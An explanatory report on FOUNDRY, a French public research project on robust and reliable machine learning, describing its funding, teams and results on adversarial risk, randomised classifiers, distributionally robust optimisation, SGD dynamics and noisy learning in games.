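# FOUNDRY: the French research project on the foundations of robust and reliable machine learning

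## What is FOUNDRY, and who runs it?

FOUNDRY is a French public research project on the theory of machine learning. Its six teams, in Grenoble, Lyon, Paris and Lille, study how a system that learns from data can stay dependable when the data are faulty, circumstances change or somebody tries to fool it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of AI research in Lyon (Abry, Borgnat and colleagues, 2025), gives the full name as "FOUNDations of Robustness and reliabilitY in machine learning". Panayotis Mertikopoulos, who works on game theory and optimisation in Grenoble, coordinates the project.

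FOUNDRY belongs to PEPR IA, France's priority research programme on artificial intelligence. It is one of the nine "targeted projects" the programme began with. Three public research bodies lead the programme: CEA (the atomic and alternative energies commission), CNRS (the national centre for scientific research) and Inria (the national institute for computer science). France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan, funds the programme.

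In slides from August 2024, CNRS (2024) described FOUNDRY's goal as a new theoretical framework for robustness. The framework should deal with attacks, corrupted data and changes in the environment without giving up fairness or privacy. The same slide has the words "pig" and "plane", apparently a reference to a well-known demonstration in which a faint, calculated change to a photo of a pig makes an image classifier label it an airliner.

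### Loss, robustness, reliability, guarantee

These four words recur in FOUNDRY's field, and a bakery example can explain them. Suppose a baker has a program that predicts each evening how many loaves customers will want the next day. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, such as the number of unsold loaves plus the number of customers who left without bread. Training the program means adjusting it until the loss over last year's sales is small.

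A forecast with a small loss on last year's sales may have a large loss on next year's. Roadworks may close the street, the till may have recorded some sales twice, or a rival may phone in false orders to spoil the forecast. These are small examples of the changed environment, corrupted data and attack in FOUNDRY's programme. The forecast has *robustness* if its loss grows only a little when such things happen. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, similarly define the property as the ability to maintain stable performance across varied and unexpected conditions.

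*Reliability* is a looser word. A baker would call the program reliable if it kept performing as well as expected, and if the baker could know beforehand how well that was. Franck Iutzeler, a Toulouse mathematician affiliated with FOUNDRY, has framed reliability as two questions: which changes over its lifetime can a system withstand, and how should one evaluate the performance to expect from it? In *Reliable Machine Learning with Distributional Robustness*, a talk for a separate research chair in Toulouse, Iutzeler (2024) also asked for methods that are "Provably robust but not too pessimistic". Excessive pessimism would make the program less useful, because a baker who prepares every night for the worst day imaginable will bake very little.

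A *guarantee* is a proved statement with its conditions attached. For the bakery, it might be that the average loss will stay below fifteen as long as demand never strays more than a tenth from last year's pattern. Unlike a run of good weeks, the proof covers every case that meets the condition, including cases nobody has tried. If demand strays by a fifth, the baker has no guarantee, although the forecast may still turn out fine. Much of the theory therefore concerns how much one can weaken the condition, and how much worse the guaranteed limit then becomes.

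Fairness and privacy complicate the baker's forecast. The baker might make it more robust by discarding unusual days as till errors, but some of those might be the feast days of a small community, whose members would then find the shelves empty. To hide what any one regular customer buys, the baker might add random noise to the sales records, which is a mild form of the corruption that a robust method has to withstand. A method that does well on one of FOUNDRY's aims can do badly on another, so it makes sense to study them together.

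### From consultation to contract

The French government launched the second phase of its national AI strategy on 8 November 2021. CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), the press release for the research programme PEPR IA, put the phase's funding at €2.2 billion, €1.5 billion of it public. Most of the phase concerned industry and the spread of AI through the economy, while PEPR IA covered upstream research.

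A mission letter gave CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to set up the programme. The fullest account of what followed is *PEPR IA*, by LISN, a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay with ties to one of the programme's original directors. LISN dates the letter to 14 December 2022, which must be a mistake, because its own chronology says the resulting projects had reached the national research agency, ANR, by mid-March of that year. December 2021 is more likely, and would also fit the national auditors' report, the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which traces the programme's design to late 2021.

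With so little time, the three directors (François Terrier for CEA, Jamal Atif for CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria) ran what LISN calls an express national consultation. They wrote to research networks, the existing AI institutes and groups that had applied for institute status and failed. With the help of five outside experts, including the mathematicians Francis Bach and Gabriel Peyré, they reduced the 252 responses to nine topics, each with enough researchers to support a project. A consortium formed around each topic and wrote a proposal of a few pages.

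Independent experts approved the nine outlines in early summer 2022, and ANR did so that autumn. The consortia submitted full versions in March and April 2023, revised them after several exchanges with the agency, and had their contracts by the end of that year. The public launch was on 25 March 2024.

FOUNDRY was selected through a procedure closer to commissioning than to an open competition, as the programme's organisers intended. The directors chose the topics first. Outside experts judged the proposals, and the final list of teams respected, in LISN's words, "delicate institutional and geographical balances". SCAI's *PEPR IA* (2024), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, distinguishes targeted projects, which gather research communities around themes that the programme defined at its start, from later calls for projects, which reach out to researchers whom those themes had missed.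 One such call offered €6 million for the mathematics of deep learning, in grants of between €600,000 and €1 million. ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025) lists the winners, including projects on generative models and on the geometry of data.

The Cour des comptes observes that generative AI had not emerged as a priority when the programme was being designed, despite broad consultation. ChatGPT appeared only after the experts had approved the nine outlines. This may be why FOUNDRY's stated aims concern learning methods in general and do not mention chatbots or large language models.

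### Money and dates

PEPR IA has a budget of €73 million. It covers six years according to CEA's press release, and CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* gives the period as 2023 to 2029. An older CNRS page, *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR*, gives five years. According to CNRS slides from 2024, the nine targeted projects, with about 50 partners, share about €43 million. Another €12 million or so was for chairs to attract researchers to France, and a similar amount was for the calls for projects. The rest presumably pays for meetings and early work on turning results into products, both of which LISN lists among the programme's expenses.

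An even split of the €43 million would give each project a little under €5 million, but FOUNDRY's actual share may be quite different. Neither its grant nor its end date appears on FOUNDRY's website, in the CNRS slides or in the launch announcement. PDE-AI, a sister project that applies the mathematics of differential equations to AI, started in September 2023 and runs until 31 August 2027. FOUNDRY's dates may be similar because it went through the same round of contracts, but that isn't enough to confirm them.

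Funding has been slow across the whole programme. The Cour des comptes found that nearly two years passed between the announcement of PEPR IA in November 2021 and the first commitment of funds in October 2023. It blamed the complicated governance of France 2030 and the habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events, but also attributed some of the delay to careful vetting. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €61.5 million of the €73 million and paid out €25 million. The auditors reported 150 researchers at work, 150 new doctoral students and nearly 90 papers accepted at conferences, two-thirds of them leading ones. These are totals for all nine projects, and the auditors did not break them down.

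The programme's leadership has partly changed since the consultation. Terrier still represents CEA, while Massih-Reza Amini now represents CNRS and Karteek Alahari represents Inria. Amini works at the Laboratoire d'Informatique de Grenoble, which also houses FOUNDRY's coordinating team.

### The six teams

That team is GHOST, a joint group of CNRS and Inria, and Mertikopoulos heads its work for FOUNDRY. The team studies game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide), optimisation, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. It is particularly interested in what happens when several learners act at once and each keeps changing the conditions under which the others learn. It also works on mechanism design, which means writing rules, such as those of an auction or a market, so that self-interested participants still produce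 a good result. FOUNDRY's website lists six permanent researchers in the team, one currently at Oxford, and five doctoral students.

Aurélien Garivier heads the team at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon. It specialises in sequential statistics, where the analyst draws conclusions while observations are still coming in and must decide when there are enough of them. The team has also studied how hard it is to find the best setting of a system from noisy measurements, and how to estimate quantiles, the values below which a given share of the data falls. Some of this work relates to privacy, one of FOUNDRY's concerns. Abry and colleagues list several papers from 2023 in which Garivier, Rémi Gribonval and others worked out how much accuracy is lost by estimating quantiles and other statistics in a way that protects the individuals in the data. These papers predate the project's public launch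 and count as background to it.

Three teams work in and around Paris. FAIRPLAY, led by Patrick Loiseau, is a joint team of Inria, ENSAE, a graduate school of economics and statistics, and the advertising company Criteo. It is the only one of the six teams with a company among its parent organizations. It studies how to predict, decide and explain when the people who supply the data have a stake in the result and may distort the data, or when competing algorithms are also learning. It focuses particularly on fairness and privacy. MILES, led by Yann Chevaleyre at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, works on adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on learned models and defences against them. It also has expertise in computational social choice, the study of procedures that combine many people's preferences into one decision.

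The remaining Paris team, headed by Florence d'Alché-Buc, comes from LTCI, the information and communications laboratory of the engineering school Télécom Paris. LTCI brings expertise in the statistics of data with complicated internal structure, quantities that researchers can only estimate by repeated random sampling, and extreme events. One of its specialities is extreme value theory, which is used to estimate the chance of events such as a flood higher than any on record. This is relevant to reliability because the failures that matter most often involve cases that barely appear in the training data.

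Émilie Kaufmann leads SCOOL, an Inria team in Lille that studies sequential decision-making under uncertainty. Much of its work is on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The team applies these methods in medicine, agriculture and ecology with outside partners. The CNRS slides list Kaufmann's CNRS bronze medal among the programme's early honours.

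The project also has three affiliates outside the six teams: Iutzeler and Jean-Michel Loubès, both professors at the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse, and Jérôme Malick, a CNRS research director at the Laboratoire Jean Kuntzmann in Grenoble.

The consortium does a lot of game theory because robustness questions are often games. GHOST, FAIRPLAY and MILES all work on it in some form. An attacker is an opponent with a goal. Analysts can treat an indifferent environment as an opponent too, by assuming it will change in the most damaging way within some limit and looking for the method that loses least under that change. GHOST, ENS Lyon and SCOOL share an interest in learners that must act while they are still gathering evidence. SAIF, another project in the same programme, approaches safety through formal methods, which use logic to check that a system meets a written specification.

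### Meetings, and how to recognise a FOUNDRY paper

On 30 June 2025, FOUNDRY and SHARP, its sister project on frugal machine learning, held a joint workshop at ENS de Lyon, alongside that year's Conference on Learning Theory. "Frugal" here means economical with data, computation and energy. The workshop's subtitle referred to Occam's razor in the age of large language models. SHARP (2025) published a programme of six talks beforehand, which gave somewhat more time to frugality than to robustness. Loiseau was to speak on how to value a dataset, and Charlotte Laclau of Télécom Paris on long-term fairness. Pierre-Louis Cauvin, a doctoral student in GHOST, was to discuss how randomness affects players who learn in games, based on a paper with Davide Legacci and Mertikopoulos. The other talks were to cover sparse neural networks, training with limited memory, and why a class of generative models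 works so well on new data.

A year later, the whole programme was due to meet in Rennes on 22–24 June 2026. PEPR IA (2026) announced the meeting as a review of the first nine projects, so FOUNDRY was presumably included. The advance timetable, PEPR IA's *Planning*, names the eight mathematics projects due to present on the opening day. It also lists three sessions on trustworthy AI, each with room for three half-hour talks, but gives no project names or titles for those talks. It is unclear what FOUNDRY presented, if anything.

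A workshop slot would be weak evidence that FOUNDRY had paid for the research, because the project's members hold other grants and much of what they publish has nothing to do with it. A paper's acknowledgements section is reliable evidence, because authors thank their funders there by grant number. FOUNDRY's number is ANR-23-PEIA-0003, which differs only in the last digit from that of the neighbouring project SHARP, ANR-23-PEIA-0008. Most papers that list FOUNDRY's number also name other funders, and authors rarely specify what each one paid for. The number shows that the project supported the work, but not whether the same results would have appeared without it.

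## How can a model withstand attacks and changes in its data?

To prove that a model withstands attacks, researchers first have to fix what an attacker may do. The usual rule lets the attacker add any perturbation τ to an input x, as long as its size is at most a chosen limit ε. The *adversarial risk* of a model h is its average loss when the attacker finds the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

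adversarial risk = E [ max over ‖τ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h(x + τ), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer, ‖τ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and E is the average over the inputs the model will receive. For a classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The adversarial risk is then the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a wrong answer, including those the model gets wrong without an attack.

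For a linear model, one can calculate the worst perturbation by hand. Suppose a model multiplies one input number by 3 and another by 4, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. On a certain input the score is 2, and the answer is right as long as the score stays above zero. If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the most damaging change is in the direction opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5, and a perturbation of size 0.4 is enough to bring it to zero. A perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the score by at most 1.5, which leaves the answer unchanged, while one of size 0.5 can lower it by 2.5 and flip the answer.

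If the attacker can now move each of the two numbers by up to 0.3, the score can fall by 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1, which is enough to flip the answer. The limit is still 0.3, but moving both numbers that far covers a straight-line distance of about 0.42. A guarantee therefore means little unless the reader knows how the size of an attack is measured. The difference between the two measures grows as inputs contain more numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 who changes them all equally can change each by only 0.009.

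Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. A formula used by Morris and Murray (2024) in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* shows why. With two classes, the adversarial risk is the ordinary risk plus the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie within a distance ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Moving the boundary out of a region with many inputs can reduce this share, even if the model then mislabels a few more inputs. Morris and Murray proved that, under some conditions on the data, the boundaries of the best robust classifiers approach that of the best ordinary classifier as ε shrinks to zero.

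### Should a classifier answer at random?

In the years before FOUNDRY, Yann Chevaleyre of MILES and several co-authors studied whether classifiers would be harder to attack if they were unpredictable. A *randomised classifier* draws the label for an input at random from a set of probabilities. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that this has no benefit when nobody is attacking, because the lowest possible ordinary risk is the same with and without randomness.

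Randomisation seemed to help against attacks. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled attack and defence as a game and concluded that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier can outperform it. They also built a randomised classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Under a strong attack it was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual defence, in which a model learns from attacked examples.

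A simpler method is to add random noise to each picture before classifying it. The possible noisy versions of an original and of its attacked copy largely overlap, so the classifier gives each label with nearly the same probability for both. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) derived a guarantee from this overlap in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. For attacks of Euclidean size α and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α and σ are both 0.5, an attacker can add at most 38 percentage points to the error rate. Doubling the noise lowers this limit to 20 percentage points.

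The formula does not depend on the classifier itself, so the guarantee holds for any neural network. But noise also hides what is in the picture. With enough noise, the classifier is just guessing, so attacks make almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, the noisy models classified just over 82% of unattacked pictures correctly, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against attacks of size 0.5.

The 55% figure from 2020 was measured against the attacks available at the time, without such a proof, and it turned out to be too high. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) introduced ARC, an attack designed for random mixtures of classifiers, which broke the 2020 defence. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) wrote that such findings cast "major doubts" on the mixtures, and asked when they are useful at all.

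The theoretical case for randomness also got weaker. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, again including Chevaleyre, examined the conflicting results in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023). They proved that for every randomised classifier on a two-class problem, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. However, the deterministic classifier may lie outside the set one started with, so somebody who has only a few ready-made networks might still gain by mixing them.

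### Three or more classes

Randomness can help a classifier withstand attacks when there are more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025), funded in part by FOUNDRY and an older grant from the same agency, explains when randomness helps. The paper compares the lowest adversarial risk that any deterministic classifier can reach with the lowest that any randomised one can.

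One of their examples has five equally likely inputs arranged in a ring, each with a different correct label. Each input has a neighbourhood, the set of points to which an attacker can move it. A deterministic classifier is safe on an input only if it gives the right label throughout that neighbourhood. Adjacent neighbourhoods overlap, and the classifier can give only one label in the overlap, so it cannot be safe on both inputs. Any three of the five inputs include an adjacent pair, so a deterministic classifier is safe on at most two, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose between the two labels in each overlap with equal probability. It is then right at least half the time wherever the attacker moves the input, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

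The general method likewise gives each input a number q, the probability that the classifier is right about it under the worst attack. If the neighbourhoods of differently labelled inputs share a point, their q's can add up to at most 1. The best classifier has the largest total of q, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. For a deterministic classifier, every q must be 0 or 1, so finding the best one is a *set packing* problem, which is hard to solve in general. For a randomised classifier, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

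Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used this to show that randomness can help only when neighbourhoods overlap in certain patterns. In one, every pair in a group of neighbourhoods overlaps, but no point lies in all of them. In another, an odd number of inputs, at least five, form a ring in which only adjacent inputs have overlapping neighbourhoods, as in the example. The same ring with overlaps and gaps swapped also counts. This explains the result for two classes. Only overlaps between different labels matter, so the labels must alternate around any ring, which is impossible with an odd number of inputs. Three inputs can't all conflict with one another either.

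The gain from randomness can be large. In one example, K inputs each belong to a different class and are all equally far apart, so that every two neighbourhoods touch at a single point and no three meet. A deterministic classifier can be safe on only one input, while a randomised one can be right half the time on all of them. With ten classes, the risks are 90% and 50% respectively, and the gap approaches 50 percentage points as K grows.

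This construction works with Euclidean distance but fails if the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, because the neighbourhoods are then boxes, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a point. Gains close to one half are still possible, but they must come from odd rings or their swapped versions.

These results concern the best conceivable classifier for a finite list of known inputs. The main text has no experiments on trained models, and few users would accept an error rate of 50%. Even with the full list of inputs, checking whether randomness helps by at least a given amount is co-NP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists for all cases. The negative result for two classes does not extend to three, which removes one reason for giving up on randomised defences, but the paper offers no replacement for the defence that ARC broke.

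### When the data react

A model's inputs can also change without an attack. If a bank publishes its rule for granting loans, applicants will adjust whatever they can to satisfy it. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) studies models that change their own data in this way. Atif works in the laboratory that houses MILES, but the paper lists other grants and is not an output of FOUNDRY.

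Retraining on fresh data may not help when a model's own decisions change that data. In a pricing example of the kind the researchers use, a baker could give away 100 loaves a day, but demand falls by 10 loaves for every euro added to the price. A baker who treats today's demand as fixed will conclude that a higher price brings in more money, and repeating the calculation keeps pushing the price up. A baker who allows for customers' reactions charges €5 and sells 50 loaves, which brings in the most money.

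For linear classifiers, Cyffers and colleagues found a close link between attacks and the way people change their data in response to a model. They assumed that only people in the unfavoured class change their data, in proportion to the model's weights. With common loss functions, the average loss is then exactly the same as if an attacker could change those people's data within a limit that depends on the weights. They also proved that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, however strong the reaction, provided that the reaction makes the classes harder to tell apart. Earlier proofs had required the reaction to be weak.

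### Preparing for many possible datasets

Often nobody knows how the data will change. *Distributionally robust optimisation* prepares for every change up to a limited size. If P is the distribution of the observed data, Q a possible future one and f the loss of a candidate model, the method solves

min over f of [ max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] ]

where E_Q[f] is the average loss under Q. W is usually the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, counting the share of data moved times the distance it moves. If a baker's records change so that a tenth of the days have 20 more customers, the cost is at most 0.1 × 20 = 2. The number ρ is the *radius*, the largest total cost the model has to withstand. In adversarial risk each input has its own limit, whereas here all the data share one budget, and the worst case may involve moving a few observations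 very far.

A bounded slope in the loss limits the worst case. This means that moving an observation by one unit changes the loss by at most L. When the plan with the smallest average distance moves a bit of data from P to its place in Q, the loss on that bit rises by at most L times the distance moved. The average distance is at most ρ, so the worst case is at most the observed average loss plus ρ × L. The baker's loss, unsold loaves plus unserved customers, has a slope of 1, because one customer more or less changes it by at most one. With an observed average of 12 and a radius of 2, the average loss cannot exceed 14 under any permitted change. Models with gentler slopes have smaller worst cases, so the method tends to favour them.

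The radius is difficult to choose. If it is large enough for the permitted set to include the true distribution, the robust loss computed in training is an upper limit on the expected loss with new data. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, explain that the original proof of this needed a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations and d the number of quantities in each. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, so in practice the radius would hardly shrink.

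A large radius makes a model too cautious. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) raises the concern that the Wasserstein version leads to "overly conservative solutions" and may guard against the wrong distributions. Iutzeler presents the method as a compromise between the observed average, which is too optimistic, and the worst possible error, which is too pessimistic and ignores the data. Too large a radius undoes that compromise. Le and Malick define a critical radius beyond which, for at least one candidate model, the robust loss equals the loss on the worst possible input, so the guarantee still holds but is no longer useful.

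Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) proved in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that a smaller radius is enough for the same kind of guarantee. Their radius shrinks like 1/√n, so four times the data halves it, however many quantities each observation has. The proof relies on smooth losses and on conditions that are hard to check. The three researchers thank MIAI, Grenoble's AI institute, for funding, so this is not a FOUNDRY result.

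Le and Malick removed most of those conditions, and their theorem covers neural networks with the usual kinks in their loss. However, the number of observations it requires grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so a large network needs a lot of data. Malick is affiliated with FOUNDRY, but that alone does not show that the project funded the work.

The other reply is about computation. According to Iutzeler's slides, the classical method is too hard to compute in most situations, and neural networks, text and images are among the difficulties. Iutzeler, Azizian, Malick and Florian Vincent developed a smoothed approximation that works with standard training methods, and released it as a Python library called skwdro. The slides don't name a funder for the library.

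### Fairness and privacy

Two talks planned for the 2025 workshop in Lyon relate to fairness. Loiseau's talk was about DU-Shapley, a method for estimating how much one dataset adds to a learning task when several owners pool their data. The method builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

Say two bakeries train a shared forecast. Training on the first bakery's records alone would cut the daily loss by 6 loaves, on the second's alone by 4, and on both by 8. If the first bakery joins first, it contributes 6 loaves and the second adds 2. If the second joins first, it contributes 4 and the first adds 4. Each bakery's credit is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 5 loaves for the first and 3 for the second.

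With 20 datasets there are over a million combinations to evaluate, and each could mean training a model. General shortcuts based on random sampling can still require a lot of computation. According to the abstract in PEPR IA's *SHARP+Foundry workshop @COLT 2025 in Lyon* (2025), DU-Shapley uses the structure of the problem to replace the full calculation with an average over a manageable number of equally likely cases. The abstract also mentions proofs about the method's accuracy and extensive numerical experiments, but gives no figures and no source of funding. The method could help to pay data owners fairly, which is a separate matter from whether a model's decisions about people are fair. The abstract does not cover privacy.

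The programme lists Laclau's talk, "Seeking for long-term fairness", without an abstract. Long-term fairness generally refers to the effects of a decision rule over time. For example, a bank may refuse loans at equal rates in two districts this year, but if refusals do more damage in the poorer district, its residents will be weaker applicants next year. The rule has then changed the data it is applied to, much as in the work of Cyffers and colleagues, and a fairness check on this year's applicants would not detect this change.

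## What happens when learning is noisy, for one model or for several competing ones?

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the usual training method makes random choices. FOUNDRY's Grenoble researchers and their co-authors have studied where this random process ends up, both for a single learner and for several that keep reacting to one another.

### Where training spends its time

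A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and each setting x of them has a loss f(x) on the training data. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) starts somewhere in it and repeatedly takes a step downhill:

x_{n+1} = x_n − η g_n

Here g_n is an estimate of the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope at x_n, and η is the *step size*. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, so SGD usually estimates it from a small random batch. A baker with 1,000 days of records might correct the forecast after looking at ten of them. If three of the ten happen to be feast days, the correction goes too far. The estimate is right on average, and its error on a given batch is the noise.

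Noise sometimes carries SGD uphill and over a ridge into another valley. With a constant step size, these crossings never stop, so one can ask what share of its time SGD spends in each valley. Earlier theory showed that SGD spends nearly all its time where the slope is almost zero, but not in which valleys it spends the most time.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, proved that the ranking approximately follows the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution. In physics, this distribution gives the share of time that a system at a fixed temperature spends in each of its states. For SGD, the long-run share of time near a level region i is roughly

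share of i ∝ exp(−E_i / η)

where E_i is the region's *energy* and the step size η takes the place of temperature. If two minima differ in energy by 0.1, SGD visits the worse one about exp(−2), or 0.14, times as often as the better one at a step size of 0.05. At a step size of 0.01, the ratio is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The theorem determines only the exponent, so these figures leave out constant factors.

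### Energy and loss

The energy of a region measures how unlikely the noise is to bring SGD there from everywhere else. Going uphill takes a run of errors that all point the wrong way, so it adds a penalty to a route, while going downhill adds none. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, a climb of height H adds a penalty of 2H/σ². The region's energy is the smallest total penalty of any set of routes that connects every other region to it.

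Suppose valley A has a loss of 0.3, valley B has a loss of 0.2, and the ridge between them is at 1. If σ² is 2, the energy of each valley is the height SGD must climb to reach it from the other. A's energy is therefore 0.8, the climb out of B, and B's is 0.7, the climb out of A, so B has both the lower energy and the lower loss. With uniform Gaussian noise, ranking valleys by energy always gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

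Real batch noise varies from place to place, so the lowest-energy valley need not have the lowest loss. If the variance in valley A is 1 instead of 2, the barrier to leaving A is 1.4. B's energy rises to 1.4 while A's stays at 0.8, so SGD will spend nearly all its time in A, the valley with the higher loss. At a step size of 0.05, it visits B only about 0.000006 times as often as A. Azizian and colleagues found a related effect with a noise model based on experiments with deep networks. In that model, the variance grows in proportion to the loss, and a minimum's flatness matters more than its depth.

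The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and grows without limit far from the centre, and that the points where its gradient is zero form a finite number of connected pieces. The noise must average zero, have no heavy tails and never vanish. This last condition fails for a network that fits every training example perfectly, because every batch then has a gradient of zero at the minimum, so SGD cannot leave it. The step size must also be constant and sufficiently small. If it shrinks during training, as in the original version of SGD, the process can settle, but where it settles depends on where it started.

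To illustrate the theorem, the researchers drew 1,000 samples from SGD runs of 20,000 steps on Himmelblau's function, a standard test landscape with two parameters and four minima. All four minima have a loss of zero, so this simulation cannot show whether SGD ranks minima of different depths as predicted.

### How long it takes to reach the best minimum

SGD can take a very long time to get close to a global minimum, a point with the lowest loss anywhere. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (2025), by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, proves upper and lower bounds on the average number of steps this takes. To leading order, both bounds equal exp(E/η), where E now depends on the starting point as well as on the landscape and the noise.

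In the example with uniform noise, the trip from A to B has E = 0.7 and takes about 1.2 million steps at a step size of 0.05, but more than 10³⁰ at 0.01. A smaller step size increases the share of time that SGD spends in the better valley in the long run, but in practice SGD may never reach that valley.

The average time depends on the hardest obstacle that SGD may run into, rather than on the easiest route. The researchers showed this on a landscape with three valleys in a row. SGD starts in the middle valley, with the global minimum on one side and a trap, a valley deeper than the middle one, on the other. Some runs fall into the trap first and then have to climb out and cross the middle valley again, which takes so long that these runs dominate the average. The exponent therefore depends on the height difference between the bottom of the trap and the ridge in front of the global minimum.

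SGD was run 500 times at each of several step sizes. A line with the predicted slope fitted the results with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line. The running times formed two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour.

If every local minimum is also a global one, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. Earlier researchers had proved that certain networks have this property if one layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. However, networks that large can typically fit their training data perfectly, and the noise may then vanish at the minimum. The theorem does not cover this case, which Azizian and colleagues leave to future work. Both of their papers on SGD acknowledge FOUNDRY's grant alongside others.

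### Several learners and Nash equilibrium

When several learners interact, each one's loss depends on the others' behaviour as well as its own. There may be no single loss that they all reduce, so game theorists look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two bakeries on the same street each decide every morning whether to bake bread or cakes. The table gives their profits, with the first bakery's listed first.

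| | Second bakes bread | Second bakes cakes |
|---|---|---|
| First bakes bread | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| First bakes cakes | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If one bakery bakes bread and the other cakes, neither gains by switching alone, so the game has two equilibria of this kind. They are *pure*, because nobody randomises, and *strict*, because a bakery that switched alone would earn less. In a third, *mixed* equilibrium, each bakery bakes bread with probability 2/3. Bread and cakes then earn the same on average, so neither bakery can gain by changing its odds.

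Some games have only a mixed equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

*Follow the regularised leader* (FTRL) is a family of rules for learning in such games. Each player i keeps a score for every action, which is the total that the action would have earned so far against the other players' strategies. In continuous time the rule is

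dy_i/dt = v_i(x)

x_i = the strategy that maximises ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ − h_i(x_i)

where y_i is the list of scores, v_i(x) lists what each action currently earns, and ⟨y_i, x_i⟩ is the average score under the mixed strategy x_i. The penalty h_i, or regulariser, stops the player from jumping straight to the action with the highest score. With the most common penalty, which is based on entropy, a bakery whose score for bread is 2 higher than its score for cakes bakes bread with probability 0.88.

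### Why noise favours pure strategies

Real players see their payoffs imperfectly. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continual random shocks to the scores. They summarized the effect as "uncertainty favors extremes". FOUNDRY funded the work, which is the basis of Cauvin's planned talk in Lyon.

In Matching Pennies without noise, FTRL circles the mixed equilibrium forever at a constant distance, measured in a way suited to the penalty. With noise, the shocks add up in the scores, and the gap between the scores for heads and tails wanders somewhat like a random walk. Under the entropy penalty, the player chooses one side 99% of the time once the gap reaches 4.6 in either direction, which eventually happens.

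Cauvin and colleagues proved that in every game with finitely many players and actions, however weak the noise, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time with probability 1. That time may be long. With two actions and the entropy penalty, the exponent in their upper bound on the average time is 100 times as large for coming within 1% of a pure strategy as for coming within 10%.

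A player who gets close to a pure strategy may move away again, but will keep coming back close to that strategy or another pure one. Play can settle only at a pure Nash equilibrium. The two bakeries can therefore end up with one baking bread and the other cakes, but not at their mixed equilibrium. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, so play never settles. On average, the players take a finite time to leave any region around the mixed equilibrium that stays clear of the pure strategies, and an infinite time to return.

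This theorem suggests a problem for randomised defences against attacks, which rely on mixed strategies. Even if a good mixture exists, an attacker and a defender who both learn from noisy results may not settle on it. The theorem does not apply directly to image classifiers, because their attackers usually have infinitely many perturbations to choose from.

The researchers found an exact condition for when groups of strategies are stable and attracting under noisy FTRL, meaning that play that starts close enough to the group will, with probability as near to 1 as one likes, stay close and converge to it. The groups are formed by taking some of each player's actions and all mixtures of them, called the *span* of those actions. A span is stable and attracting exactly when it is *closed under better replies*, which means that from any point in the span, every change of strategy that leaves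 a player at least as well off stays inside the span.

When the first bakery bakes bread and the second bakes cakes, either one would lose by switching, so this outcome is closed. A single outcome is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player always gains by switching, so only the whole game is closed.

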